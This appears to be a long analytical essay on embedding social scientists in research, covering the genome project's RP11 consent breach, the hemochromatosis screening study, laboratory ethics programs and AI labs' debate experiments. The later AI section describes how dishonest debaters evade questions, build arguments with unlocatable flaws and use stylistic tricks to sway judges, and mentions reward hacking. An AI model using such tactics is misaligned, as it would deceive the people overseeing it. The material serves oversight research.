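The project's leaders commissioned De Jong, who now worked at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, to build new libraries, even though he had made some of the ones they were trying to replace. On March 23, 1997, he advertised in the Buffalo News for 20 volunteers. Five or six hundred people came forward, and he took the first ten men and ten women whom genetic counselors approved.

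Each volunteer gave blood and received a small cash payment, which left no written record. The samples reached de Jong's laboratory labeled with numbers instead of names, and his staff replaced those numbers with their own without recording which new number matched which old one. He then picked one man's sample and one woman's at random. The only names were on the signed consent forms, which Roswell Park kept in sealed envelopes in a locked cabinet.

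The form told each volunteer that "we expect that no more than 10% of the eventual DNA sequence" would come from their DNA. De Jong chose this figure because he thought the project would combine ten new libraries. The guidance set no limit on any one person's share.

The guidance required the funding agency to approve the consent form before anyone recruited donors. So either an official approved the 10 percent line in 1997 or the agency did not follow its own rule. Federal officials examined the form that summer and objected to another clause, in which donors gave up any claim to profits. That clause was removed by August. Yet in September 1998 Collins wrote as if his staff had only recently discovered the 10 percent line.

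In August 1997, five months after the advertisement, de Jong's laboratory began to distribute the library made from the man's blood. Scientists called it RP11, a name that now also refers to the man. *A Bacterial Artificial Chromosome Library for Sequencing the Complete Human Genome* (2001) reports that the library's fragments averaged 178,000 letters and covered the genome 30-fold, meaning that they added up to about 30 copies of it. The fragments overlapped so much that they left few gaps, and the project's researchers, who were in a hurry, could get nearly all the DNA they needed from one man.

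### A rival and a new deadline

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a commercial venture, later known as Celera, to sequence the genome. The next month he and his colleagues promised to finish by 2001, four years before the public project's deadline and at a fraction of the cost. *The Human Genome Project* (House Committee on Science, 1998) records a June 17 hearing on how private companies' plans affected the government program, at which Patrinos and Collins testified.

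In September Collins announced that the public project would finish in 2003 instead of 2005 and publish a working draft by 2001. By then its leaders were moving towards taking 60 to 90 percent of the sequence from RP11. Maynard Olson, who ran one of the sequencing laboratories, called this a "de facto drift" away from a mosaic.

On September 20 Collins emailed senior staff that he had been "feeling uneasy" about the consent form. He noted that the guidance he had signed with Patrinos suggested several donors but did not limit how much one person could contribute. The form did give a figure for that contribution. The word "expect" did not strictly forbid exceeding it, he wrote, "but how far can we push this?"

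The leaders could let the guidance's general rule lapse without telling anyone, since a sequence that was 90 percent RP11 would still technically have several donors. But they had to seek permission to depart from de Jong's exact figure, because a volunteer had signed a form that contained it. De Jong was a cloning expert, and his figure did not come from the ethics program.

They could have asked RP11 himself, but they knew only that he was one of ten men, so they would have had to ask all ten. Any man who refused might be the donor. Even if each man had only a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 40 percent. The guidance had presented the impossibility of contacting donors again as an extra protection for them, but that impossibility now gave the project a reason not to ask for their consent.

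In October Collins joined a conference call with the chair of Roswell Park's review board. According to a participant's notes, he warned that keeping to 10 percent would devastate the project's momentum, and gave finding disease genes quickly as the medical reason for speed. Days later, on October 27, the board voted unanimously against trying to find the ten men and ask for new consent. It gave several reasons:

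- The form had expressed an expectation, which was not a guarantee.
- Reaching the men would be difficult and might expose RP11's identity.
- Delay would itself be unethical, because so many people stood to benefit from the genome.

The lawyers and ethicists Undark consulted were mostly unconvinced. Paul Appelbaum of Columbia University thought a reasonable person would have understood the 10 percent line as the team's intention. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, pointed out that the line was a substantial part of what the form told donors about confidentiality. He would at least have checked whether the men were in the phone book, and he didn't think asking them would necessarily have put RP11 at greater risk.

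The argument about delay is the weakest, because it would excuse breaking almost any promise in a large medical project. It also exaggerates the delay that asking would have caused. Laboratories could have worked on the first 10 percent while someone made the telephone calls. If a man had refused, de Jong could have recruited a new donor using a different form. His last library had taken five months from advertisement to first shipment, although the laboratories would have needed more time to prepare a new one for sequencing.

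Appelbaum also thought it odd for the head of a funding agency to discuss the case directly with the board's chair, since this could pressure the board. Collins agrees that the call was unusual but says the situation justified it, and denies pressuring the board. In November Olson emailed Collins to protest that the director of a major genome center was arguing that the form "did not really mean what it said". Olson had served on the committee that reviewed the Working Group two years earlier.

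### What was left of the guidance

When the project published its draft in February 2001, just over 74 percent of the sequence came from RP11. De Jong, who ran a laboratory that built the libraries, was the second-largest donor, and four libraries made from his DNA supplied about another 9 percent. Two men had therefore provided at least 83 percent of a sequence that the leaders had planned as a mosaic of different donors.

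The guidance had still changed whose DNA was sequenced. In 1996 the laboratories were about to sequence DNA from people who in some cases had never agreed to it. Five years later most of the draft came from a volunteer who had met a genetic counselor, signed a form and stayed anonymous. The six old libraries named in the published paper supplied only about 13 to 16 percent of the draft, as the leaders had intended, but unnamed libraries supplied another 8 percent. Collins could not say whether review boards had approved any of the unnamed ones.

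Readers of the Nature paper could not have known most of this. It described the libraries as coming from anonymous donors chosen by a kind of lottery, which was not true of the six old ones. Collins now says that it's always good in hindsight to be transparent, but that he didn't consider the issue major enough to need deep debate. Appelbaum can imagine a defence of using RP11, but not of concealing what the project had done.

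More than 70 percent of the most widely used reference genome still comes from one man, the donor known as RP11. The idea of using many donors has since returned for the scientific reason that one man's DNA cannot represent human variation. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's *Population Sampling and Representation* describes a new reference built from many people's genomes, with its own consent process for new volunteers in New York.

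### Difficulty or haste?

Collins and Eric Green, a later director of the genome institute, say the main reason for relying on one library was technical. People's genomes differ in structure, with some having long stretches that others lack, so joining fragments from ten people would produce more errors than joining fragments from one. RP11 was also further along in preparation than the other new libraries.

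Waterston agrees that such differences cause trouble, but only in certain regions of the genome. He recalls them as a minor consideration and says the project was short of time. "We didn't have a second library to go to," he told Undark. Two of his former colleagues at Washington University also remember a shortage of libraries. De Jong's records show that his second new library was unfinished in September 1998. He thinks the leaders "didn't want to lose the race". Patrinos says they were "pretty panicky" about losing to Celera. Collins accepts that Celera was "in the air" but denies that it drove the decision to hurry.

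Waterston, de Jong and Patrinos have the better case. Patrinos shared responsibility for the decision and gains nothing by blaming panic. Collins himself had approved the statement in 1996 that there was no scientific reason to rely on one person, and the idea that people's genomes differ was not new in 1998. The consent form also became a problem within months of Venter's announcement, which fits their account. Still, the two explanations overlap, because mixing ten libraries would have taken extra work, and that mattered much more once there was a race.

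The leaders were also partly responsible for the shortage of libraries. By October 1998, the month of the board's vote, Simon's group at Caltech had finished its first library under the new rules and had material for a second. It stopped there because it had heard there was "no longer a great deal of interest" in new libraries. *Bacterial Clone Libraries That Are Currently Available for Human Sequencing*, an undated table, includes a Caltech library with 16-fold coverage, so RP11 was not the only large library for long. In *Library Resources for BAC End-Sequencing*, de Jong reports that the Department of Energy was meanwhile paying him to make RP11 bigger.

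### Was RP11 harmed?

Many of the experts who criticised the review board doubt that RP11 suffered any concrete harm, and Collins agrees. American employers and health insurers can no longer legally discriminate based on genetic information. Identifying someone from a DNA sequence is also still difficult without a sample of that person's DNA for comparison. With a sample, identifying RP11 would be easy whether he had contributed 70 percent of the genome or 7 percent.

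The legal protection is a poor defence of the 1998 decision, because the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act came ten years later. The argument about samples is stronger, but it concerns only whether someone could identify him. Anyone who identified him after the project published its draft in 2001 could have read most of his genome in a public database, when nobody could cheaply sequence it from a blood sample. Collins and Patrinos had themselves written in 1996 that the risk of harm would be greater with very few donors. They also thought the probability of harm was low, and it has probably fallen since.

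R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, thinks RP11 "was probably misled" but doesn't know whether he was exposed to more risk. Appelbaum thinks the broken promise matters even if nothing bad happened to RP11, because research volunteers have to be able to trust the form they sign. He says a long history of such deceptions has damaged trust, especially in minority communities. According to a 2010 study of the reference genome, RP11 had both African and European ancestry and probably identified as Black or African American.

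RP11 probably still doesn't know. Collins and Green say they have never tried to tell the Buffalo volunteers and that the board's decision does not allow them to. Another reason for silence, Greely suggests, is that a donor who learned of his importance might sue. In Undark's *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research*, Misha Angrist argues that staying silent to avoid liability compounds the original deception. It may no longer be possible to contact RP11 privately, since Roswell Park says it no longer has the consent forms and de Jong doesn't know where they are. A public announcement is probably the only way left to reach him, and Patrinos now thinks it would be a good idea to "tell everybody what happened".

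### Would the Working Group have stopped it?

The Working Group no longer existed when Collins wrote his email, so any answer is an inference from its earlier behavior. It had produced guidelines on consent for this kind of sequencing, and its members would probably have objected to ignoring a consent form. They were also willing to quarrel with Collins in public, as Andrews's resignation had shown. The Roswell Park board met in private and represented only Roswell Park, whose laboratory had made the library.

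But the group would first have had to hear about the problem. Only five weeks passed between Collins's email and the vote, and people had already complained that the institute's staff kept information from the group. As with gene patents, its members could easily have assumed that someone else, in this case a local review board, was handling the matter.

Even if the group had known, it could not have blocked a library, and it would have had to persuade the man who wanted to use RP11. Olson had much more technical standing than most ethicists and knew in September that the project was moving away from a mosaic, but his objections did not change the plan.

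The group therefore probably would not have stopped the project from relying mainly on RP11. It might have persuaded Collins to have the ten men contacted, or to describe the donors accurately in the 2001 paper, since either would have been much easier for the project than giving up the library. Disclosure seems more likely, because the group could have threatened to publish the facts itself, even though it could not give orders.

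## What happened when social researchers joined the laboratory teams?

In December 1998, seven weeks after the Roswell Park board voted not to contact the ten men, the NIH tried a different way of using social researchers by calling for a large study of genetic screening that would include them on the scientific team from the start. A social researcher on the team might hear about a problem like the one with RP11's consent form early enough to act on it.

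Karabin and colleagues regard this as the first ELSI research embedded in a larger scientific study. They argue that embedding constrained the researchers, and they support this by comparing this work with the ELSI program's earlier grants on cystic fibrosis.

### Two screening tests

People use the carrier test for cystic fibrosis mainly to make decisions about having children, because two healthy carriers can have a child with the disease. This brought abortion into the debate over screening. Some scientists thought research that would advance such screening should stop. In 1991, the ELSI program helped pay for studies of screening, which other NIH institutes had failed to fund. Investigators proposed their own projects, mainly to find out how testing would affect people.

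The results came too late for the early debate, but doctors' organizations eventually used them. The genome institute (NHGRI) brought the grantees together in a consortium, and an independent panel reviewed their data at an NIH conference in April 1997 and made recommendations on testing. NHGRI says it then worked with the professional bodies for obstetricians and medical geneticists on guidelines for voluntary carrier testing in the general population. The independently funded research thus reached clinical practice, but this took more than six years, and NHGRI does not identify a recommendation that would have been different without it.

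Hereditary hemochromatosis looked like a much easier case. Patients absorb too much iron, which can build up and damage the liver, heart and joints. Doctors treat it by regularly removing blood. In 1996 scientists found HFE, the gene responsible for most cases. Most white patients have two copies of a variant called C282Y, so a DNA test could identify people at risk before they had symptoms. One person Karabin and colleagues interviewed recalled that genome scientists held the disease up as the "poster child" for genomics in medicine.

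In 1997 the ELSI program and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention invited experts to consider whether everyone should have the test. The experts agreed unanimously that it was too early to recommend testing everyone. Nobody knew how many people with two copies of the variant would become ill, and a positive result might cause distress or the loss of a job or insurance. NHGRI reports that the experts concluded the DNA test had no advantage over measuring iron in the blood for the general population and added unnecessary risk. Their recommendations for further research helped shape the call for proposals the following year.

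### What the call for proposals fixed

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and the genome institute's ELSI program issued *Iron Overload and Hereditary Hemochromatosis Study* (1998), a call for five to seven clinical centers to screen 100,000 adults. The budget was $30 million over five years.

The call set out most of the ELSI work in advance. Researchers were to ask participants what they knew and thought about genetic testing, how they had experienced the screening, how the results had affected them and their families, and whether anyone had stigmatized or discriminated against them. Between 2,000 and 4,000 people would answer a first questionnaire, and everyone who had a full clinical examination would answer a longer one. The first questionnaires were to run from October 2000 to September 2002, with the last follow-up in September 2004.

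Researchers could propose additional studies of ethics, economics or health policy, but NHLBI warned that the policy questions "may be beyond the scope of the main study". The study's steering committee and NHLBI's project office would have to approve each proposal, and priority would go to those that did not interfere with the main objectives. NHLBI also expected to review and approve papers before publication. These rules are some of the best evidence that embedded researchers had less independence than scholars with ordinary ELSI grants.

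Karabin and colleagues overstate the restrictions when they describe the ELSI component as a quantitative study that left out the views of people who might have declined screening. NHLBI also wanted interviews or focus groups with 20 to 40 people from each of several ethnic groups, and it told the centers to try to find out why people refused to take part. In another substudy, the centers would randomly assign 2,000 more patients to receive an invitation to take either a DNA test or a blood-iron test, to see which test patients found more acceptable.

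Their description fits somewhat better with the plan that the researchers then wrote. The HEIRS Study's protocol, *Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening Study* (2001), kept two ELSI substudies, one of them qualitative. But its five main ELSI aims all concern participants, and it relies on forms that they would fill in themselves. Staff would send only one reminder to anyone who did not return a form. They would read the forms aloud on request, but they expected most people with poor literacy to stay out of the study. A survey like this could easily miss the people with the most reason to distrust screening.

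Some of what looks like containment is how large clinical studies operate. The doctors had to follow a detailed plan too. NHLBI specified whom to recruit, which blood samples to take and when, because a study in several cities has to collect comparable data. It also let applicants propose the interview methods and questionnaires, much as it let them propose the iron levels that would count as high. The ELSI program was a sponsor of the study, so its own officials had helped set the limits on the embedded researchers.

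The embedded researchers also gained some influence over the study. NHLBI originally planned a steering committee made up of the heads of the centers and an NHLBI officer. By January 2001, the chair of the ELSI subcommittee also had a seat. The first ELSI questionnaire now went to all 100,000 participants, although the ELSI questions took less than three minutes to answer.

It is harder to find a medical procedure that changed because of them. The researchers decided to tell every participant the result of the DNA test, because they thought it would be wrong to withhold it. They also planned to ask patients' relatives how they had felt about being contacted, and to consider changing the procedure if many had been alarmed. An ethicist or psychologist may well have prompted either decision, but the protocol does not record who argued for each one or what the doctors would have done otherwise.

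### What the embedded researchers found

Of the 99,711 people in the main screening results, 299 had two copies of C282Y, according to NEJM Clinician. *Twenty-Five Years of Contemplating Genotype-Based Hereditary Hemochromatosis Population Screening* describes how Power and colleagues compared 2,654 participants. More than half of those with two copies reported worry, but a positive result did not seem to do serious harm, since changes in general and mental health were similar whatever the result.

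The study of discrimination was more valuable because so little was known. Critics had warned that if a program screened 100 million people, about 28,000 would suffer discrimination even if it happened to only 5 percent of those who tested positive. In *Genetic screening for iron overload* (2007), researchers asked people a year after screening whether they had had problems with insurance or employment. Of the 832 who replied, three had problems that the researchers could verify, whereas a rate of 5 percent would have meant about 42.

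Two of the three had trouble with life insurance and one with long-term care insurance. None had trouble with health insurance or employment. All three had high iron levels but not the genetic variants the researchers were looking for, so the ordinary blood test would have identified the same people.

These results are reassuring, but they cover only the first year. The 832 people were just 37 percent of the 2,253 whom the screening had identified as at risk. People afraid of losing insurance could have refused to join the study or skipped the later examination. Even so, this was much better evidence than the ELSI program had before. In 2000, its reviewers had listed systematic data on genetic discrimination among the things it had been less successful at producing.

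Independent scholars would have struggled to do this research. The eight cystic fibrosis awards of 1991 averaged $125,000, too little to test 100,000 people and follow up those at risk. Joining a medical study gave the ELSI researchers access to its participants, laboratories and staff.

### Who stopped universal screening?

Doctors did not start screening everyone for hemochromatosis. Karabin and colleagues say the study's findings led to advice against universal screening, and that the embedded ELSI research helped inform the guidelines. If they are right, this would be a considerable success for embedding, because the technology's supporters had hoped for the opposite result.

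The findings on discrimination are unlikely to have influenced the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, when it recommended against routine genetic screening for hereditary hemochromatosis in 2006. The findings appeared in October 2007. Whitlock, Garlitz and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the task force in *Screening for hereditary hemochromatosis* (2006), and their literature search ended in February 2005.

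The reviewers' questions were also medical. They asked how many people with two copies of C282Y became ill, whether early treatment helped, and whether doctors could identify groups at higher risk before genetic testing. They did use the screening study, but for its data on liver disease. The upper estimates of how many people with two copies would eventually become ill ranged from 10 to 33 percent, and the evidence was too limited for a more precise figure.

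USPSTF's *Screening for Hemochromatosis* (2007), a published version of the task force's advice, does warn of social harms: screening could label people as ill, make them anxious and make it harder for them to get insurance. But the experts at the 1997 meeting had raised similar concerns before the embedded study began. If the task force had known the study's results on insurance, it would have had less reason to worry. Its medical reasons were probably enough by themselves to advise against screening, because it found that the disease was rare and the evidence that early treatment improved people's health was poor.

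The embedded researchers could have influenced the advice informally. Emily Harris, one of the reviewers, was also an author of a paper on the screening study's design, so she knew the project well. But there is no sign of this in the reviewers' questions. Karabin and colleagues also cite the American College of Physicians' 2005 guideline as advice against screening. By the task force's account, the college was assessing a different test, the use of blood-iron tests to look for early disease, and found too little evidence to recommend for or against it.

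American Medical News (2005) reported that most organizations were already advising against using the DNA test on the general population by May 2005. In the same article, Paul Adams, a physician who helped lead the screening study, said that "not everybody is marching towards bad complications" of the disease.

The 1997 meeting is more likely to have influenced the decision. It advised against universal screening when enthusiasm for the newly discovered gene was high, and the NIH responded by paying for research instead of promoting the test. The anthropologist Nancy Press co-wrote the meeting's published statement and later worked on the screening study. But doctors and geneticists also signed the statement, and they might have reached the same conclusion without her because no one was sure how many people would fall ill. Social researchers probably contributed to the decision, mainly as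 invited experts before they were embedded in teams.

*Hemochromatosis*, a 2024 review, still says that doctors should not screen the general population for HFE variants. The argument may not be over, though, and the evidence that could change the policy is again medical. In *Testing and Management of Iron Overload After Genetic Screening–Identified Hemochromatosis*, Savatt, Johns and colleagues (2023) studied 144 people found through genetic screening to have two copies of C282Y. Nearly 37 percent had iron overload that nobody had recognized. Savatt and colleagues want experts to reconsider whether to report such results to patients.

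### Was embedding a form of containment?

Karabin and colleagues see the hemochromatosis study as part of a longer struggle over what ELSI researchers could question. They cite Lori Andrews, who recalled that all but one of the ELSI projects funded in one round under Collins concerned two genes his own research group was studying. The 1996 restructuring took policy work out of the program, and the genome institute's 2003 plan then presented closer work with scientists as the main way to deal with social problems. Karabin and colleagues think embedding ELSI researchers in scientific teams completed this change, because the researchers could study how patients experienced screening but could not effectively question whether it should go ahead.

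The arrangement was meant to bring genetics into medicine, yet it ended with doctors deciding not to screen everyone. This is weak evidence against Karabin and colleagues' argument, because the reasons were mostly medical. The embedded researchers' own findings favored screening, and Karabin and colleagues point out that the scientists treated them as support for taking genomics further into the clinic. A proper test of the argument would need a case in which the medical evidence favored screening and the embedded researchers objected, which didn't happen in the hemochromatosis study.

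Karabin and colleagues have good evidence that the research became narrower, but weaker evidence about why. Some of their interviewees attribute the move towards embedding partly to the need to show that the expensive genome project had improved people's health. Scientists also wanted help recruiting more diverse participants. Both motives would favor practical research in clinics even if nobody wanted to silence critics. In 2000, NHGRI's reviewers recommended more legal, historical and philosophical studies, and independent grants continued. Karabin and colleagues also acknowledge that the restructuring arguably gave the ELSI program more control over its research agenda.

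Embedding therefore probably limited what these researchers could ask, whether or not anyone intended this. The loss would be more serious if embedding replaced independent research instead of adding to it.

The genome institute later used the model in other large projects. One, from 2007 to 2023, linked genetic data with electronic medical records, and another, from 2011 to 2023, studied the clinical use of gene sequencing. The institute now often requires an embedded ELSI team in its large collaborations. Simon Outram and colleagues, whom Karabin and colleagues quote, say such a team is in a "peculiar and uncomfortable position". The team has to help introduce genomic medicine while also looking for problems that might be reasons to hold it back.

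### Asking questions at the bench

In 2003 Congress extended the idea to nanotechnology, requiring the national research program to combine work on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with the technical research. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, developed a more deliberate test of what an embedded researcher could do. In his method, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist or humanities scholar spends time in a laboratory and, as decisions arise, discusses them with the scientists. They talk about what made a decision necessary or possible, what considerations affect it, what the alternatives are, and what might result from each.

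Suppose a chemist has run out of a toxic solvent and is about to order more. She is thinking about price, purity and the fact that she used it in her last experiment. When the social researcher embedded in her lab asks about alternatives, she remembers that a group down the hall uses something safer. They discuss the effects of switching, including easier disposal and a week's delay for testing. She tries the safer solvent and keeps using it. The researcher has not given her any advice, and may not know enough chemistry to do so.

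Fisher and his colleagues have reported changes in materials, safety practices and the direction of research. The method is well suited to the first and third of the four questions about influence, because a change of solvent, for example, is specific enough to find in a laboratory's records, and the person answering the social researcher's questions often has the authority to make it.

It is harder to establish what would have happened without the embedded researcher. The chemist might soon have heard about the safer solvent anyway, and she may give a friendly visitor too much credit. The embedded researcher usually both prompts the change and writes about it, sometimes with the scientists. Roop Mahajan, who ran the Colorado laboratory where Fisher first tried the approach, wrote papers about it with him. Both had reason to want the experiment to work, though that doesn't make the reports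 false.

STIR researchers compare pairs of laboratories, which can show whether the same questions work in different settings. But measuring the effect of the questions requires one laboratory in the pair to go without them, at least for a while. It would also help if someone outside the project judged the changes from laboratory records, without knowing which laboratory had received the questions, and checked two years later which changes had lasted.

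Most changes of this kind are small, because a chemist can choose a solvent but usually not the laboratory's purpose. They can still matter, for example to people who breathe the solvent's fumes. STIR requires some time and curiosity from scientists but leaves every decision to them, which probably helps explain why they let the social researchers in.

### When the arrangement broke down

The anthropologist Paul Rabinow wanted much more than this. In 2006 he and Gaymon Bennett set up the Human Practices division of SynBERC, a federally funded center for synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms. They hoped that anthropologists and biologists would work out together what the research should aim at, rather than have the anthropologists act as watchdogs or study the consequences afterward. Their book *Designing Human Practices* (2012) describes the experiment and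 how the center eventually rejected it. Rabinow and Bennett blame the center's internal politics, including the unequal power of the anthropologists and the biologists.

Ana Viseu had a less ambitious job but reached a similar conclusion. She spent three years as the in-house social scientist at Cornell University's nanotechnology facility. *Caring for nanotechnology?* (2015) reports that she was welcome to observe as long as she did not disturb anything. The facility could point to her as evidence that it took society seriously, while the engineers carried on as before. Once she was there, looking after social concerns was no longer really the engineers' job.

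Both accounts come from the social scientists, and laboratory directors seldom publish their side. The scientists could fairly reply that they had promised their funders working technology by a certain date. Rabinow was asking them to rethink the purpose of their work with him, though he could not do that work himself, and it was not obvious what they would get in return. Engineers who share expensive equipment also have good reason to ask what a social scientist contributes. If nobody had agreed beforehand whether she was there to advise, to study them or to object, they could be disappointed in her without acting in bad faith.

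This defense works better for SynBERC's biologists than for the people who designed Viseu's post. A center may reasonably decline to let an anthropologist help set its goals. But if it hires a social scientist to satisfy a legal requirement and gives her no decision to influence, it has little reason to complain that she changed nothing.

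## How have AI labs and alignment teams used social scientists so far?

Two researchers at OpenAI suggested that AI companies study the people who judge their systems, though no law required it. They thought their own methods might fail because nobody knew enough about human judgment.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, reasoned that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. A developer can instead ask people many questions about which of two answers is better and train a system on their replies, but the system will also learn their mistakes. According to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the paper, for example, people's judgment of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally". People also lack the knowledge to judge some answers, and as systems improve, they will give more wrong answers that sound right to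 the people judging them.

One proposed remedy was debate, which Irving and others described in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and picks a winner. Suppose one system recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no better objection, the second wins, and the judge has only had to check how long an expedited passport takes. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that systems trained only to win would learn to tell the truth.

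Irving and Askell suspected that debate between AI systems would correct a judge's biases if the judge was good enough, and that otherwise the systems would learn to exploit those biases. They didn't know whether people were good enough judges.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. In one game they had tried, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel that each debater chose. The honest player usually won. But in an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Such experiments used no machine learning and required people who knew how to design studies of human reasoning.

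### The debates at OpenAI

OpenAI said it would hire social scientists to work on this full time. The Reflection-Humans team ran the experiments in late 2019, and its main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Barnes had been a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). Christiano is a computer scientist. Only Ouyang, who had a doctorate in psychology, had the sort of training the paper called for.

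*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues began with free-form debates and judges recruited online, who rushed through the task. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team settled on short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

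Dishonest debaters kept finding ways around the rules. They ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, so the team made each round concentrate on one disputed claim. They then exploited vague wording by deciding later what they had meant. The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so a liar who improvises is likely to contradict himself. (A computer program can be copied in this way. For people, the team had to approximate it, for example with teams of two.)

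These experiments changed a technical design. The earlier rules are still on record, along with the failures that led the team to replace them. But the design was a research protocol, and the people who changed it had run the experiments themselves.

They could not solve the next problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their example is a very large number that is known not to be prime but whose factors nobody knows. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X, and then that it has none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The judge sees only that one person trusts a complicated argument and the other doesn't. Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct such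 arguments for every physics question they were studying.

Better psychology would not obviously help, because a perfectly unbiased judge with ten minutes to spare would face the same problem. The experiments on people had been valuable to the engineers, but had also given them a reason to stop running more. Barnes and Christiano concluded that machine learning experiments or theory would probably be more useful for the next step. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since worked on the theory of debates that avoid the problem.

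### Are people good enough judges?

Other groups kept testing debate, with mixed results. Parrish and colleagues reported a negative result in *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Researchers at New York University hired debaters for a longer version, and one of the researchers, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes them as half of the university's debate team. The debaters could quote from a story that the judge had not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Judges did better when the debaters were more skillful, but worse when the single adviser was.

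The judges in these experiments usually had no opinion of their own. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied judges who did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on obscure scientific subjects, and designed the study so that about half of them started with a mistaken general belief. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two AI systems and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but it did not improve when people had a single adviser instead of a debate. When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

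Debate clearly helped these people, but they could have got half the answers right by guessing, and OpenAI's team had been aiming for 90 percent on its own questions. Replacing people with weaker AI judges does not reliably solve the problem. In the simplest version of the test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

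Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could win a debate. They wrote detective-story debates in which one side, sometimes the honest one, used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. Among 369 people, these tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points. The study was too small to show which trick worked. It also kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, which exaggerates the effect of an average trick, though a system trained to win debates would select its tricks in much the same way.

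So the threshold question was still open seven years after Irving and Askell asked it. Other researchers wrote in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that studies of this kind of AI supervision had rarely examined people's tendency to defer to a system that seems to know more than they do. Psychologists had studied this tendency for years in other settings.

### A handful of jobs

Many readers remembered the title of the 2019 paper "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" better than its contents. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent several years trying to enter the field later estimated that it offered perhaps two jobs a year, at most, of the kind the paper described. These jobs suited people with a doctorate, experience of large experiments on human subjects and the ability to program, so an anthropologist or sociologist who answered the paper's call would probably have found nothing to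 apply for. An applicant for one such job at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding and included no questions about research on people.

This seems a fair reading of the paper, which listed many disciplines but described only one kind of experiment in detail. Others have wanted a much larger role for social science. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) proposes treating alignment itself as a social science problem and giving it to diverse teams.

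The debate research did spread. Bowman's 2023 slides on Anthropic's work present debate between AI systems as the company's main approach to supervising models on questions people can't answer, and list Irving and Askell among their sources. Carro and colleagues credit a 2026 study by Zachary Kenton and others with the first evidence that training models through debate reduces reward hacking, or passing a check by exploiting its flaws. If a lab adopts the method for a released model, Irving and Askell's 2019 paper can reasonably be credited with some influence.

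Ouyang had a more visible effect on products. He was first author of the 2022 paper on training OpenAI's language models to follow instructions by using people's rankings of their answers, and ChatGPT grew out of that work. So a psychologist helped lead one of the most important changes in how companies train AI. But Christiano and others had already trained systems on human preferences in 2017, and OpenAI would almost certainly have tried this on language models without a psychologist. Ouyang also worked as an ordinary member of a technical team, not as its social scientist.

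### Who touches training?

In 2025 and 2026, some social scientists in and around the labs helped decide how a model should behave, but more of them measured how people used it afterward.

At Anthropic, Askell leads work on the character of the company's model, Claude, and on its constitution, a document used in training that sets out how Claude should behave. This work directly affects training, but Askell is a philosopher, not a social scientist. A better example of social science is a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this experiment to Claude's constitution, about being accessible to people with disabilities. An engineer could find the change, and the earlier constitution shows what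 Anthropic would otherwise have used. It's harder to say whether the change lasted, because the company has since replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. Anthropic's economists and its researchers on societal impacts mostly study how people use Claude.

OpenAI's clearest case is its work with more than 170 mental health experts, including psychologists and psychiatrists. In October 2025 it announced that they had helped it change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They wrote ideal answers and rated ChatGPT's, so they affected training directly. OpenAI reported large improvements, by a standard that it and the experts had set. However, it brought them in to advise on one problem, at a time when it faced lawsuits and bad publicity over that problem. OpenAI's economists, like Anthropic's, mainly measure how AI is used and what effects it has.

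Google DeepMind has gone furthest in engineering a social process. Its researchers used participants' judgments to train a system to write statements that small groups of people with opposing political views could endorse. They published this as research in 2024, and no released model is known to have changed because of it.

The UK AI Security Institute, which Irving joined after working at DeepMind, employs social scientists to measure how models can affect people. It can test a model and warn the developer, but it can't order a company to retrain the model or delay its release. The genome project's Working Group was in a similar position, though the institute has a far better research staff.

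### The persuasion experiments

The institute's persuasion research shows how good the measurements can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing how well AI systems and skilled humans persuaded 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers came from the institute and three universities, and included the political scientist Helen Margetts.

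In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something harmless.

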